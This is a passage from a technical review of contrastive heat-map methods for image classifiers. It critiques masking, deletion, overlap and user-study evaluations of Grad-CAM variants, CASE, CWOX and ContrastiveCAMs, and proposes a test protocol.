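To test large changes, Wang and Wang used five datasets of classes that look alike: 200 kinds of bird, 100 of aircraft, 101 of food, 102 of flower and 196 of car. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on each and selected the images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they computed two maps, a plain one from the logit and a weighted contrast. They then kept only the image regions where the map was positive, or only those where it was negative, and blurred the rest.

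They measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, which depends only on the difference between their logits. If a map correctly identifies what favors one class over the other, keeping its positive regions should raise the share and keeping its negative regions should lower it. The table gives the average share of the second-ranked class with Grad-CAM:

| Dataset | Original image | Positive kept, plain map | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, plain map | Negative kept, weighted |
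|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

The plain map failed the second half of the test on every dataset, because keeping only the regions it marked as evidence against the second class raised that class's share. On the bird images, keeping the positive regions raised the share from 0.290 to 0.406, but keeping the negative regions raised it slightly more, so the first increase is not evidence that the map found what favors the second class.

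Blurring alone probably causes much of this rise. It removes evidence for both classes, which tends to bring their logits closer together and pull the share towards 0.5. This effect can't explain the weighted results, which move well past 0.5 when the positive regions remain and far below the starting point when the negative ones do. A random mask of the same size would have shown how much movement to expect from blurring alone, but Wang and Wang's table does not include one.

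They repeated the test with zeros and with the average color in place of the blur, and with a second method that works like HiResCAM. That makes 120 comparisons between a plain and a weighted map, and the weighted map moved the share further in the expected direction in all of them. But the comparisons are far from independent, because the weighted maps for the top two classes nearly mirror each other. On the bird images, keeping the positive regions for the second class is almost the same measurement as keeping the negative regions for the first class, and the two gave the second class shares of 0.776 and 0.752.

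### What the reproduction confirmed

In the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues, the second class's share on the bird images again rose much further with the weighted contrast than with plain Grad-CAM. It rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with plain Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast. With XGradCAM, a variant that weights the gradients by the activations, it rose to 0.504 with the plain version and 0.785 with the weighted one. Retraining the network raised the plain Grad-CAM result by 0.055 from Wang and Wang's 0.406, which gives some idea of how much these numbers vary, but the gap between the plain and weighted maps is much larger.

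Wang and Wang's main test divided each map at zero, so the plain and weighted maps could leave different amounts of the picture visible, which may have biased the comparison. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both maps and found the same pattern. As in the original study, keeping the plain map's negative regions raised the second class's share, this time to 0.402.

The two teams' heat maps differ in their signs, which also matters for this test. In every image that Eriksson and colleagues show, plain Grad-CAM had much larger negative areas than positive ones, whereas Wang and Wang had reported the opposite for methods without a contrast. When Eriksson and colleagues adapted FullGrad, another gradient method, to keep signs, its maps were negative everywhere, so dividing them at zero would leave nothing to compare. They had to rescale these maps first, and a rescaled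 map shows only which regions favor a class more than other regions in the same image do.

The results on vision transformers were mixed. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer to recognise food, but most of its Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the picture, with or without the contrast. The few good examples came from attention layers that they selected image by image. A different technique, which follows the attention from layer to layer and weights it by gradients, worked better. On a dish that the network had difficulty classifying as either pad thai or a rice dish, this technique highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other. Starting from the probability made the maps more detailed. But Eriksson and colleagues did not run the masking test on any transformer, so the only evidence for these maps is that they look right. The attention technique also multiplies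 several gradient-weighted layers together, which makes it nonlinear in the gradient, so starting it from the probability doesn't produce an exact weighted contrast of the single-class maps.

### Whether the contrastive map was bound to win

Eriksson and colleagues object that both experiments use the class probability to measure success. They argue that a map computed from the probability will do better on this measure than one computed from the logit, so the results are unsurprising.

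For the small changes, this objection is right, and the experiment provides no independent evidence that the weighted contrast is a good explanation.

The result of the masking experiment is less predictable, because blurring half a picture is a large change and the gradient at the original image doesn't determine its effect. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient within each channel and enlarges a coarse grid, and either step could have made the map inaccurate. When the weighted contrast passes this test, it shows that a local calculation at the last convolutional layer gives useful information about the effect of removing parts of the photograph.

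The comparison is still uneven, because only one of the two maps is meant to explain the difference that the test measures. It is a reasonable way to check whether the weighted contrast explains that difference, and to warn people against reading plain Grad-CAM as an answer to "why this class rather than that one?" It doesn't show that plain Grad-CAM is unfaithful to the logit, or that the particular weights matter. Wang and Wang did not include the max contrast in the masking table, and it should do about as well as the weighted contrast on images with two leading classes. A more demanding test would compare the weighted contrast with other contrastive maps and with methods that do not use gradients.

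### Unnatural images and the choice of fill

Another weakness of masking, which affects every map, is that a network never trained on pictures with holes may respond to the holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows that deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels can change a network's prediction even when most of the picture is still easy to recognise. In the paper's comparisons, deleting pixels often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones on any of the four networks tested.

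The shape of the masked area may also reveal the class. If a mask follows the outline of a bird, the bird's shape is still visible. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, cite this problem as one of their reasons for not ranking explanation methods by faithfulness.

One study examined how the fill, the content that replaces the removed part, affects three sound classifiers. The researchers first replaced entire recordings and found that none of the fills was neutral. With zeros, the highest-scoring class was silence for two of the classifiers and music for the third. With each frequency set to its average level, one classifier labelled 857 of 1,100 recordings as mains hum. With random noise, the leading classes were white noise and static.

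A fill of 0 is neutral in the three-class example because it makes all three logits 0. But suppose a tester covers the husky's eyes in a real photograph with white, and the network responds to the white patch as more snow, which raises the snow feature from 1 to 2. The logit difference falls from 0.5 to −1, whereas removing the eyes alone would have lowered it to −0.5. The fill causes a third of this drop, because taking the difference between two logits cancels the fill's effect only to the extent that it is the same for both classes.

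García-Peguinho and colleagues also measured how the logits move when only part of a recording is masked. They drew a line through the space of all 527 class logits, from the fully masked recording to the original, and found that 41% to 77% of the movement was at right angles to it. A test that tracks only one class's score misses this movement. Some of it occurs because features affect the classes differently, not because of the fill. The husky example uses a neutral fill, yet the same calculation gives 24% when only the blue eyes are missing and 67% when only the eyes remain.

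The choice of fill can also change which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and found that their ranking on the deletion test depended on the fill. They also found a trade-off among existing fills, because those that removed the most information produced images least like the ones the network was trained on.

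Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. An image generator asked to fill in the removed background will paint more snow, so the prediction will hardly change and the snow will appear unimportant. They instead generate a fill for each network that brings the inputs to its last layer close to zero, so that mainly the biases determine the logits. This fill is less informative, but it may still favour one class over another because their biases may differ.

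Cohen and colleagues use the generator more contrastively. They remove the 10% to 50% of the image that a map ranks highest, then have the generator fill the gap using the name of the second-ranked class. A map succeeds only if the network then predicts that class. They also check that the evidence for the class lies in the repainted area or was there before. A change to an unrelated class counts as a failure, which excludes many of the odd predictions that ordinary masking causes.

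This design fixes the foil in advance, but the generator both removes evidence for the first class and adds evidence for the second, so a map could score well by marking a region where it is easy to paint a wolf. Cohen and colleagues also had to exclude classes that the generator draws poorly. Many of these are fine-grained classes, for which contrastive explanations are most needed.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes two other responses. One is to retrain the network on images without the highlighted pixels. Several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in this test. Retraining makes the masked images familiar to the network, but it tests a new network. If the blue eyes were masked in every image, a retrained husky classifier would learn to rely on something else, and the drop in its accuracy would understate how much the original relied on the eyes. The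 other response, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills each gap with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the images less unnatural.

### Local sensitivity and removal

Even with a perfect fill, ranking features by the effect of removing them can give a different order from ranking them by gradient. The husky probability is more sensitive to a small change in snow than to one in body, but removing body changes it by 0.140 and removing snow changes it by 0.098. A tester who compared the two rankings would conclude that the gradient ranks these features wrongly, even though the gradient is exact for small changes.

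Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give body 0.137 and snow −0.088, much closer to the effects of removal, partly because the method and the test use the same reference point. For linear models, Picard and colleagues prove that the deletion test favors input times gradient and integrated gradients if the tester replaces features with zeros, but favors the plain gradient if the tester adds random noise to them instead. Zeroing a feature changes a linear score by the weight times the feature's value, whereas the average size of the change from noise depends only on the weight.

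The two tests differ most when a feature already equals the fill. If the husky stood on grass, the snow feature would be 0. Replacing it with 0 would change nothing, but adding noise between 0 and 1 would reduce husky's lead over wolf by 0.25 on average. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, notes that regions whose values match a constant fill can receive low scores even when they are important.

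Redundant features cause another mismatch. Suppose a network needs only one blue eye to recognise a husky. Removing either eye alone has no effect, and the gradient for each may be zero, but removing both changes the prediction. Tests that remove features one at a time will miss this, and the results of tests that remove groups of features depend on how the tester forms the groups. Using the logit difference doesn't help, because the problem comes from how the features combine, whichever classes the tester compares.

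### Metrics designed for contrast

Elisha and colleagues propose four deletion scores for maps that compare classes or groups of classes. For each image, A is the predicted class, and B is the second-highest-scoring class in the same semantic group, such as convertible for a sports car. They black out the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps of 10%, compute a quantity from the softmax probabilities at each step, and summarise the results by the area under the curve:

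- **CCS** (contrastive contrastivity score) uses the map for B against A and measures p_A − p_B. Removing what favors B should increase A's lead.
- **CGC** (class group contrastivity) uses the map for A against the rest of its group. It averages the fall in p_A and the mean rise in the probabilities of the group.
- **PGS** (pointwise group score) uses a map for the whole group and measures the mean fall in the probabilities of its members.
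- **CGS** (contrastive group score) uses a map for one group against another. It averages the mean fall in the first group and the mean rise in the second.

In the husky example, the map for wolf against husky ranks snow highest. Removing snow increases p_husky − p_wolf from 0.233 to 0.436, so the map scores well on CCS.

Elisha and colleagues tested five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two vision transformers. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) integrates gradients through several layers of the network. Score-CAM weights each channel by masking the image with it and measuring the class score. The version of SHAP used here averages gradients over several baselines. Higher is better in every column except the last.

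| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | Ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 | 11.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 18.5 |

All four new scores rank the methods in the same order, and ordinary deletion gives nearly the same order. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how well each method finds influential regions in general. The results include neither random maps nor contrastive scores for single-class maps, so it is impossible to tell how much the contrast contributed.

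CCS also gives higher scores to confident predictions, because it measures A's lead after masking without subtracting A's initial lead. If we add 9 to the husky logit, p_husky − p_wolf stays above 0.99 whichever single feature we remove, so a bad map would get almost the same score as a good one. Other classes also affect CCS because it subtracts probabilities instead of logits. Removing body in the original example reduces the probability gap from 0.233 to 0.178.

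The scores are not on comparable scales, so the lower CCS and CGC scores don't support Elisha and colleagues' inference that explaining a class is harder than explaining a group. The group scores are also hard to reconcile with their definitions. Each group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the mean fall in PGS cannot exceed 0.2. If the published scores are percentages, none could be above 20, yet all five are. Adding up the group's probabilities instead of averaging them might account for this.

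Xie and colleagues used contrastive deletion scores that multiply probabilities together and choose pixels by a threshold. Elisha and colleagues reasonably object that the threshold works badly for dense maps with few zeros. They are less persuasive when they criticize one of these scores because IIA ranked only third on it. This assumes that IIA is the best method, which the comparison was supposed to establish, and three of the four researchers had helped develop IIA.

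### A test protocol

The weaknesses of these experiments suggest a procedure for testing a contrastive map:

1. **Fix the foil first.** Choose it before computing any maps, for instance the true class after an error and the runner-up otherwise. Keep the same foil throughout the test, even if masking causes another class to overtake it.
2. **Measure the logit difference and the probability separately.** Record y_t − y_f and p_t after each removal, along with their values for the original image. If p_t falls and the difference stays the same, the removed features separate the target from some class other than the foil.
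3. **Test both signs.** Remove the regions that favor the target and, in a separate run, those that favor the foil. The logit difference should fall in the first run and rise in the second. Remove equal areas for every map.
4. **Include random and single-class maps.** The random maps should be as smooth as the real ones, because scattered pixels and solid patches disturb a network differently. The target's heat map for another image is a simple choice.
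5. **Change the fill.** Use at least two fills, and check the logit difference on an image that consists of nothing else. If one of the two classes leads by a wide margin there, the fill is not neutral between them.
6. **Group the results by the original lead.** Wang and Wang's threshold excluded confident predictions, on which Eriksson and colleagues found smaller differences between the plain and weighted maps. An average over all images would hide this.

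Checking whether the maps for two classes differ is also useful, but it is a separate test from faithfulness, because two very different maps can both be wrong. Williamson and colleagues report class sensitivity separately from faithfulness for CASE.

The second and fourth steps change the conclusion even in the three-class example. The table shows the effect of removing only each map's top-ranked feature. The random row gives the average over the three features.

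| Map | Feature removed | Change in husky probability | Change in husky–wolf logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky logit | Body | −0.140 | 0 |
| Husky–wolf logit difference | Blue eyes | −0.233 | −1 |
| Random | Any of the three | −0.092 | −0.167 |

The single-class map is better than chance when judged by the probability, but worse than chance when judged by the logit difference because its highest-ranked feature is the one that husky and wolf share equally.

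## Testing whether a contrastive explanation is informative

How informative a contrastive map is depends on what a reader learns from it when they already know the prediction and have seen the single-class map or the map for another class. The maps for husky against wolf, (0, 1, −0.5), and wolf against husky, (0, −1, 0.5), are both perfectly faithful to the logit difference, but a reader who has seen one learns nothing from the other.

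### When another map adds something

Because of the zero-sum rule, the last map in a complete set of probability maps never adds anything. A reader who has the husky and wolf maps on a common scale can work out the cat map by adding them and reversing the signs:

(0.0576, 0.2271, −0.1064) + (0.0349, −0.2214, 0.1151) = (0.0925, 0.0057, 0.0087)

This sum also shows what the wolf map adds to the husky map. If the two maps were exact opposites, they would sum to zero. The remainder comes entirely from cat, and nearly all of it is in the entry for body. The wolf map therefore adds only a comparison of the two leading classes with the others, which is usually very little information when those two have almost all the probability. A third map is worthwhile when a third class is a serious candidate, like the shiny cowbird in one of Wang and Wang's photographs.

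Eriksson and colleagues also obtained nearly complementary maps for the two leading classes, with one map positive where the other was negative. The zero-sum rule produces such convincing-looking pairs whether or not the method locates the evidence correctly. Suppose a programming error swaps the values for blue eyes and snow. The husky map becomes (0.058, −0.106, 0.227) and the wolf map becomes (0.035, 0.115, −0.221). Both maps are now wrong, though they are still as complementary as before.

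### The overlap test

Williamson and colleagues tested class sensitivity by measuring how much the maps for an image's two leading classes overlap. They took the top 5% of pixels by value in each map and computed the share common to both sets. For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept the ones it classified correctly. They then used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%, and a method passed if the p-value was below 0.05.

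CASE, a projection method, was compared with five other heat-map methods on four networks trained on ImageNet. Two of the five were Ablation-CAM, which weights each channel by how far the class score falls when that channel is switched off, and LayerCAM, which gives each cell its own weight.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
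| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Grad-CAM's p-value was 1 on ResNet and VGG, so its maps for the two classes reliably shared more than half of their top pixels. On ConvNeXt the p-value was 0.87, so the median overlap could have been above or below 50%.

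The 50% threshold is lenient, because two random maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels. A small p-value is evidence that the median overlap is below 50%, but it doesn't measure how far below. With hundreds of images, a method whose maps share nearly half of their top pixels could pass.

The result for DenseNet depends on which layer the maps come from. Those in the table come from the network's last convolution. When Williamson and colleagues instead used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. Grad-CAM's p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 1, so with that layer it would have failed on all four networks.

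They attribute the difference to the sparseness of the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels are active for an average class, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. They think a few selective channels separate the classes better. But each convolution in a DenseNet adds only a few channels to those from earlier layers. In DenseNet-201, the last convolution produces 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so fewer than 20 active channels out of 32 is not especially sparse. A map from this layer also leaves out 98% of the channels the classifier uses, and its two versions may differ because each shows only a small part of the evidence.

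Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from five random starting points, and every method passed each time. This rules out a lucky training run as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the layer.

### Low overlap and new information

CASE's success on this test is partly built in. Suppose that two classes are each other's only contrast class, and let u and v be their logit gradients, scaled to length 1, with cosine c between them. CASE replaces u with u − cv and v with v − cu. The product of the two results is

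(u − cv) · (v − cu) = c − c − c + c³ = −c(1 − c²)

Each result has a squared length of 1 − c², so the cosine between them is −c. The more alike the two gradients are, the closer to opposite CASE makes the results. In the experiments, CASE used three contrast classes, multiplied the result by the activations and removed negative values, so this relation holds only loosely. The projection still makes the maps for similar classes less alike, regardless of how the network distinguishes those classes.

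The cosine also gives a simple measure of new information. If the best multiple of the first map is subtracted from the second, the share of the second map's squared length that remains is 1 − c². For husky and wolf, with all three features equal to 1, the results are:

| Pair of maps for husky and wolf | Cosine | Share of the second map that is new |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.87 | 25% |
| CASE, each with the other as its only contrast class | −0.87 | 25% |
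| Probabilities | −0.93 | 13% |
| Logit differences | −1 | 0% |

CASE reverses the sign of the cosine but does not change the share of new information. The two logit-difference maps would get a perfect score on an overlap test because no feature is positive in both, yet the second map adds no information to the first. A random map paired with its own negative would also get a perfect score.

Overlap between two classes' maps can also be correct. The body has a positive value in both the husky and wolf probability maps because it separates both classes from cat. A method that removed this overlap to make the maps more distinct would remove accurate information about the classifier.

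The logit maps score well in the last column partly because each includes evidence that both classes share. A reader who has both maps, signed and on the same scale, can subtract one from the other to get the contrast, so the contrastive map contains no information that the pair lacks. It does save the reader from having to find a small difference between two similar pictures, and Miller criticised explanations that require this of people. Whether this makes a contrastive map more informative depends on what people can see in it, which an overlap score cannot measure.

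#### What happened when the pixels were removed

Williamson and colleagues also removed the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. The table gives the average fall, where a larger number suggests a more faithful map:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
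| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

CASE did about as well as the other methods. Its difference from Grad-CAM was not statistically significant on any network. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM. On VGG, only LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as significantly better on VGG, but its table shows Grad-CAM++ well behind CASE.

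This experiment used only the map for the correct class, which was also the predicted class. It did not test the runner-up's map, which must differ from the first for a method to pass the overlap test. A method could therefore do well on both tests with an accurate first map and a meaningless second one. The second map could be tested by removing its top pixels and checking whether the runner-up's score falls relative to that of the predicted class.

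### When one class dominates

Most of the evidence for the weighted contrast comes from images with at least two plausible classes. Eriksson and colleagues repeated their masking test on bird images whose runner-up had a probability below 0.1. The table gives the leading class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, using Grad-CAM and blurring:

| Runner-up's probability | Original image | Positive kept, plain map | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, plain map | Negative kept, weighted |
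|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Below 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.442 | 0.351 |

On the confident images, keeping the positive regions gave almost the same result with either map, partly because a share of 0.985 can hardly rise further. The negative regions left more room for a difference, and there the weighted map had an advantage of 0.09, down from 0.16 on the uncertain images. But Eriksson and colleagues saw no visible difference between the two kinds of map when the runner-up's probability was close to zero.

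They suggest that the foils partly cancel one another. On these images, the runner-up's probability was often below 0.001 and much closer to the third class's than to the leader's. The foil weights are then spread over many classes whose maps point in different directions, so the average map is small. Subtracting it leaves a map close to the plain one.

If all the gradients have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the plain gradient and the weighted contrast is 0.71 with one foil and 0.95 with ten equally probable foils. Eriksson and colleagues also found that gradients tend to be longer for classes with higher logits, and they estimate that a dominant class's map is three to four times as strong as the others. If the target's gradient is three times as long as each foil's, the cosine with ten foils rises to 0.99, and the weighted contrast looks almost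 the same as the plain gradient.

One proposal is to normalise each class's map before combining the maps. This would give the foils more weight, but it would also break shift invariance, because adding the same gradient to every class changes the maps' lengths by different amounts.

The foil gradients cancel only when the weight is spread over foils that have little in common. High confidence alone does not cause this. For example, adding 9 to the husky logit leaves the weighted contrast unchanged, because wolf still has 88% of the foil weight. If the ten leading foils were all seabirds with similar gradients, their average gradient would still be large, and the contrast would still remove what they shared with the target.

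A specific foil avoids the problem, since the logit difference doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided. Eriksson and colleagues point out that this is useful after an error, when the true class is the natural foil even if the network gave it almost no probability. Suppose the animal in the husky picture is really a cat. The weighted contrast ranks blue eyes first because it mostly compares husky with wolf and gives cat only 12% of the foil weight. The husky-minus-cat contrast is (2, 0.5, 0), which shows that body caused most of the error. In a network with hundreds of classes, the true class could easily have less than 1% of the foil weight.

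The overlap test says nothing about this use, because Williamson and colleagues excluded every image that the network misclassified.

### Whether people learn more from the maps

CWOX first compares groups of easily confused classes, then compares the classes within each group. Xie and colleagues tested it both by deleting pixels and with people. For the deletion test, they used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They multiplied the probability of a class by 1 minus the probability of the other classes in its group, then measured how far this score fell when they removed the pixels whose values in the explanation map were at least half of the map's maximum. They penalized maps with many such pixels.

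On ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, the average score was 0.068 for separate single-class maps, 0.070 for maps that contrasted each class with all the other top classes at once, and 0.082 for CWOX. Restricting the foils to close competitors therefore helped more than contrasting with all the other top classes, which barely changed the score. The measure favors CWOX, though, because it compares each class with the same foils that CWOX uses. A map can also score well by highlighting evidence that the classes share. Removing the body from the husky picture lowers the score for husky against wolf from 0.379 to 0.328, even though the difference between the two logits doesn't change.

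The user study tested informativeness more directly. Participants saw a photograph, two labels that ResNet-50 confused and a heat map for each label. They had to match the maps with the labels and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The two groups were 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates with no experience of training deep networks. Each participant used only one of three methods: separate maps, CWOX, or SCOUT, an older contrastive method that multiplies one map by the inverse of the other.

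| Group and measure | Separate maps | SCOUT | CWOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates, accuracy | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Undergraduates, accuracy | 40% | 51% | 75% |
| Postgraduates, confidence | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Undergraduates, confidence | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the separate maps were useless for this task or even slightly misleading. CWOX has a large advantage in both groups. However, the maps came from RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records the effect on the output. The result therefore supports contrast in general but doesn't show that gradient maps would do as well.

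The matching task also depends on what people already know about the objects. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the network confused the labels ambulance and police van for an emergency vehicle. The CWOX map for ambulance highlighted a red cross, which most people would match correctly without knowing anything about the network. If the network had instead recognised ambulances by the shape of the road, a faithful map would have been harder to match than an unfaithful one that highlighted the cross. Maps that agree with human expectations therefore score better on the task. People also need only one good map to match both correctly, since the other map must go with the remaining label.

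Other studies offer weaker support. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier study with 26 participants in which accuracy was 71.1% with no explanation, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 77.8% with regions chosen to distinguish two classes. None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual level. The gain from contrast was also small in the GPT-2 study with graduate students.

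*Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring what a contrast adds. Participants saw one explanation of a face classifier's prediction and rated how well they understood it, then saw a second and rated how much it added. They rated a contrastive explanation as adding more after a single-class one (Grad-CAM or LIME) than a single-class one added after a contrastive one. However, the contrastive method was not gradient-based. The experiment also relied on participants' own ratings, and people can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do. Williamson and colleagues cite research in which visual explanations increased trust in a model even when it was wrong.

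A better experiment would combine the two designs. Participants would see the prediction and a single-class map, then predict how editing the photograph would change the network's preference between two classes. Half would then receive a contrastive map and the rest a second single-class map, and everyone would predict the effect of further edits. The difference in improvement between the groups would show what the contrast added. The photographs should include some where the network relies on unexpected evidence, so that participants can't predict the effects just from knowing what a husky looks like.

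### Using the maps to change the network

An explanation can also be informative by helping developers fix a fault. Setpal and Liu used ContrastiveCAMs, their pairwise heat maps, to train networks to ignore the background. Their main test was Waterbirds-100, where every training photograph shows a waterbird by water or a landbird on land. In the shifted test photographs, the backgrounds are swapped.

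The ordinary training loss adds up the contrast between the true class and each competitor over the whole heat map, so evidence in the background lowers the loss just as evidence on the bird does. Setpal and Liu changed the loss so that any contrast in background cells raises it, whichever class the contrast favors. Their method needs a mask separating object from background for each training image, but it needs no masks when the network is in use.

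The husky picture shows the effect if its correct label is taken to be wolf. The ordinary loss, −log p_wolf, is 1.37 when snow has no weight in the wolf logit and 1.02 when it has its actual weight of 0.5, so training encourages the network to use the snow. With the ground and sky marked as background, the new loss is 1.37 without the snow weight and 1.77 with it, so training discourages the network from using the snow.

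With a ResNet-50 and 7 by 7 heat maps, the new loss raised accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds photographs from 41.7% to 73.3%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 98.7% to 94.4%, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is reliable in those photographs. With 14 by 14 maps, accuracy on the shifted photographs rose from 38.4% to 79.1%.

This is a large practical gain, but it does not show that contrasting classes helps. Waterbirds has only two classes, and Setpal and Liu note that a single-logit map is already contrastive in that case. GALS, an earlier training method, used Grad-CAM maps equivalent to theirs for this task and reached only 54.5%, so the improvement over GALS must come from how the new loss uses the maps.

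Other methods achieved much of the same gain or exceeded it. Causal Feature Alignment, which uses the same masks to adjust the network's internal features, reached 72.7%, and the difference from 73.3% is well within the variation between runs. Adding training images with each bird pasted onto the other class's background gave 90.6%. This worked so well on Waterbirds because the added images resembled the test images.

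The results for Spawrious, a set of generated images of four dog breeds, are more relevant to contrast. In its hardest setting, the new loss raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.5%, while GALS lowered it to 78.7% and pasting in new backgrounds lowered it to 43.0%. Setpal and Liu suspect that the earlier methods lowered accuracy because they relied on ordinary maps. That is plausible, but their method differs from GALS in both the map and the loss. Training with the new loss and ordinary maps would separate the two effects.

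#### Whether the maps predict the failures

In the same experiments, Setpal and Liu also measured the share of each network's contrastive map, ignoring signs, that fell on the background. If this share is informative, networks with a lower share should perform better on images with unfamiliar backgrounds. The table gives the results for 7 by 7 maps. EBL penalises positive attribution to the background, and context masking trains on images with the background removed.

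| Training method | Waterbirds, share on background | Waterbirds, shifted accuracy | Spawrious, share on background | Spawrious, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loss | 12.9% | 73.3% | 14.9% | 87.5% |
| Causal Feature Alignment | 17.1% | 72.7% | 43.1% | 81.8% |
| Context masking | 22.5% | 61.7% | 48.1% | 78.5% |
| GALS | 36.2% | 54.5% | 28.1% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary training | 46.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% | 81.5% |
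| EBL | 56.0% | 51.3% | 21.4% | 81.2% |

On Waterbirds, the share of the map on the background predicts accuracy on shifted photographs well, with only the last two rows of the table out of order. All six networks scored above 91% on ordinary photographs, so the maps revealed a weakness that ordinary accuracy did not show. On Spawrious, where contrastive and ordinary maps can differ, the network trained with the new loss has the lowest background share and the highest accuracy. The other five networks show no clear pattern; EBL, for example, halved the background share without improving accuracy.

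Setpal and Liu ran a more direct test on Hard-ImageNet, whose photographs contain strong background cues. When they covered the object with a gray mask, the ordinary network still classified 82.4% of the photographs correctly. Training with the new loss reduced this to 50.1% and reduced the share of the map on the background from 68.5% to 35.9%. The network's behavior therefore changed along with its maps, although accuracy on the unmasked photographs also fell, from 95.8% to 91.4%.

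The precision of the masks mattered less on Waterbirds than on Spawrious. When Setpal and Liu moved, rotated and resized the masks until they overlapped the originals by only about half, accuracy under distribution shift was still 72.6% on Waterbirds. In the hardest Spawrious setting, it fell from 87.5% to 82.2%, which removed nearly all of the gain over ordinary training. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that the maps are accurate in detail.

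Even after training with the new loss, the network was 21 percentage points less accurate on shifted Waterbirds photographs than on ordinary ones, although only 12.9% of its heat map fell on the background. Some of that gap may come from background information that earlier convolutions carry into the cells covering the bird. The loss does not restrict what those cells contribute, and any such influence would look like evidence from the bird on the heat map.
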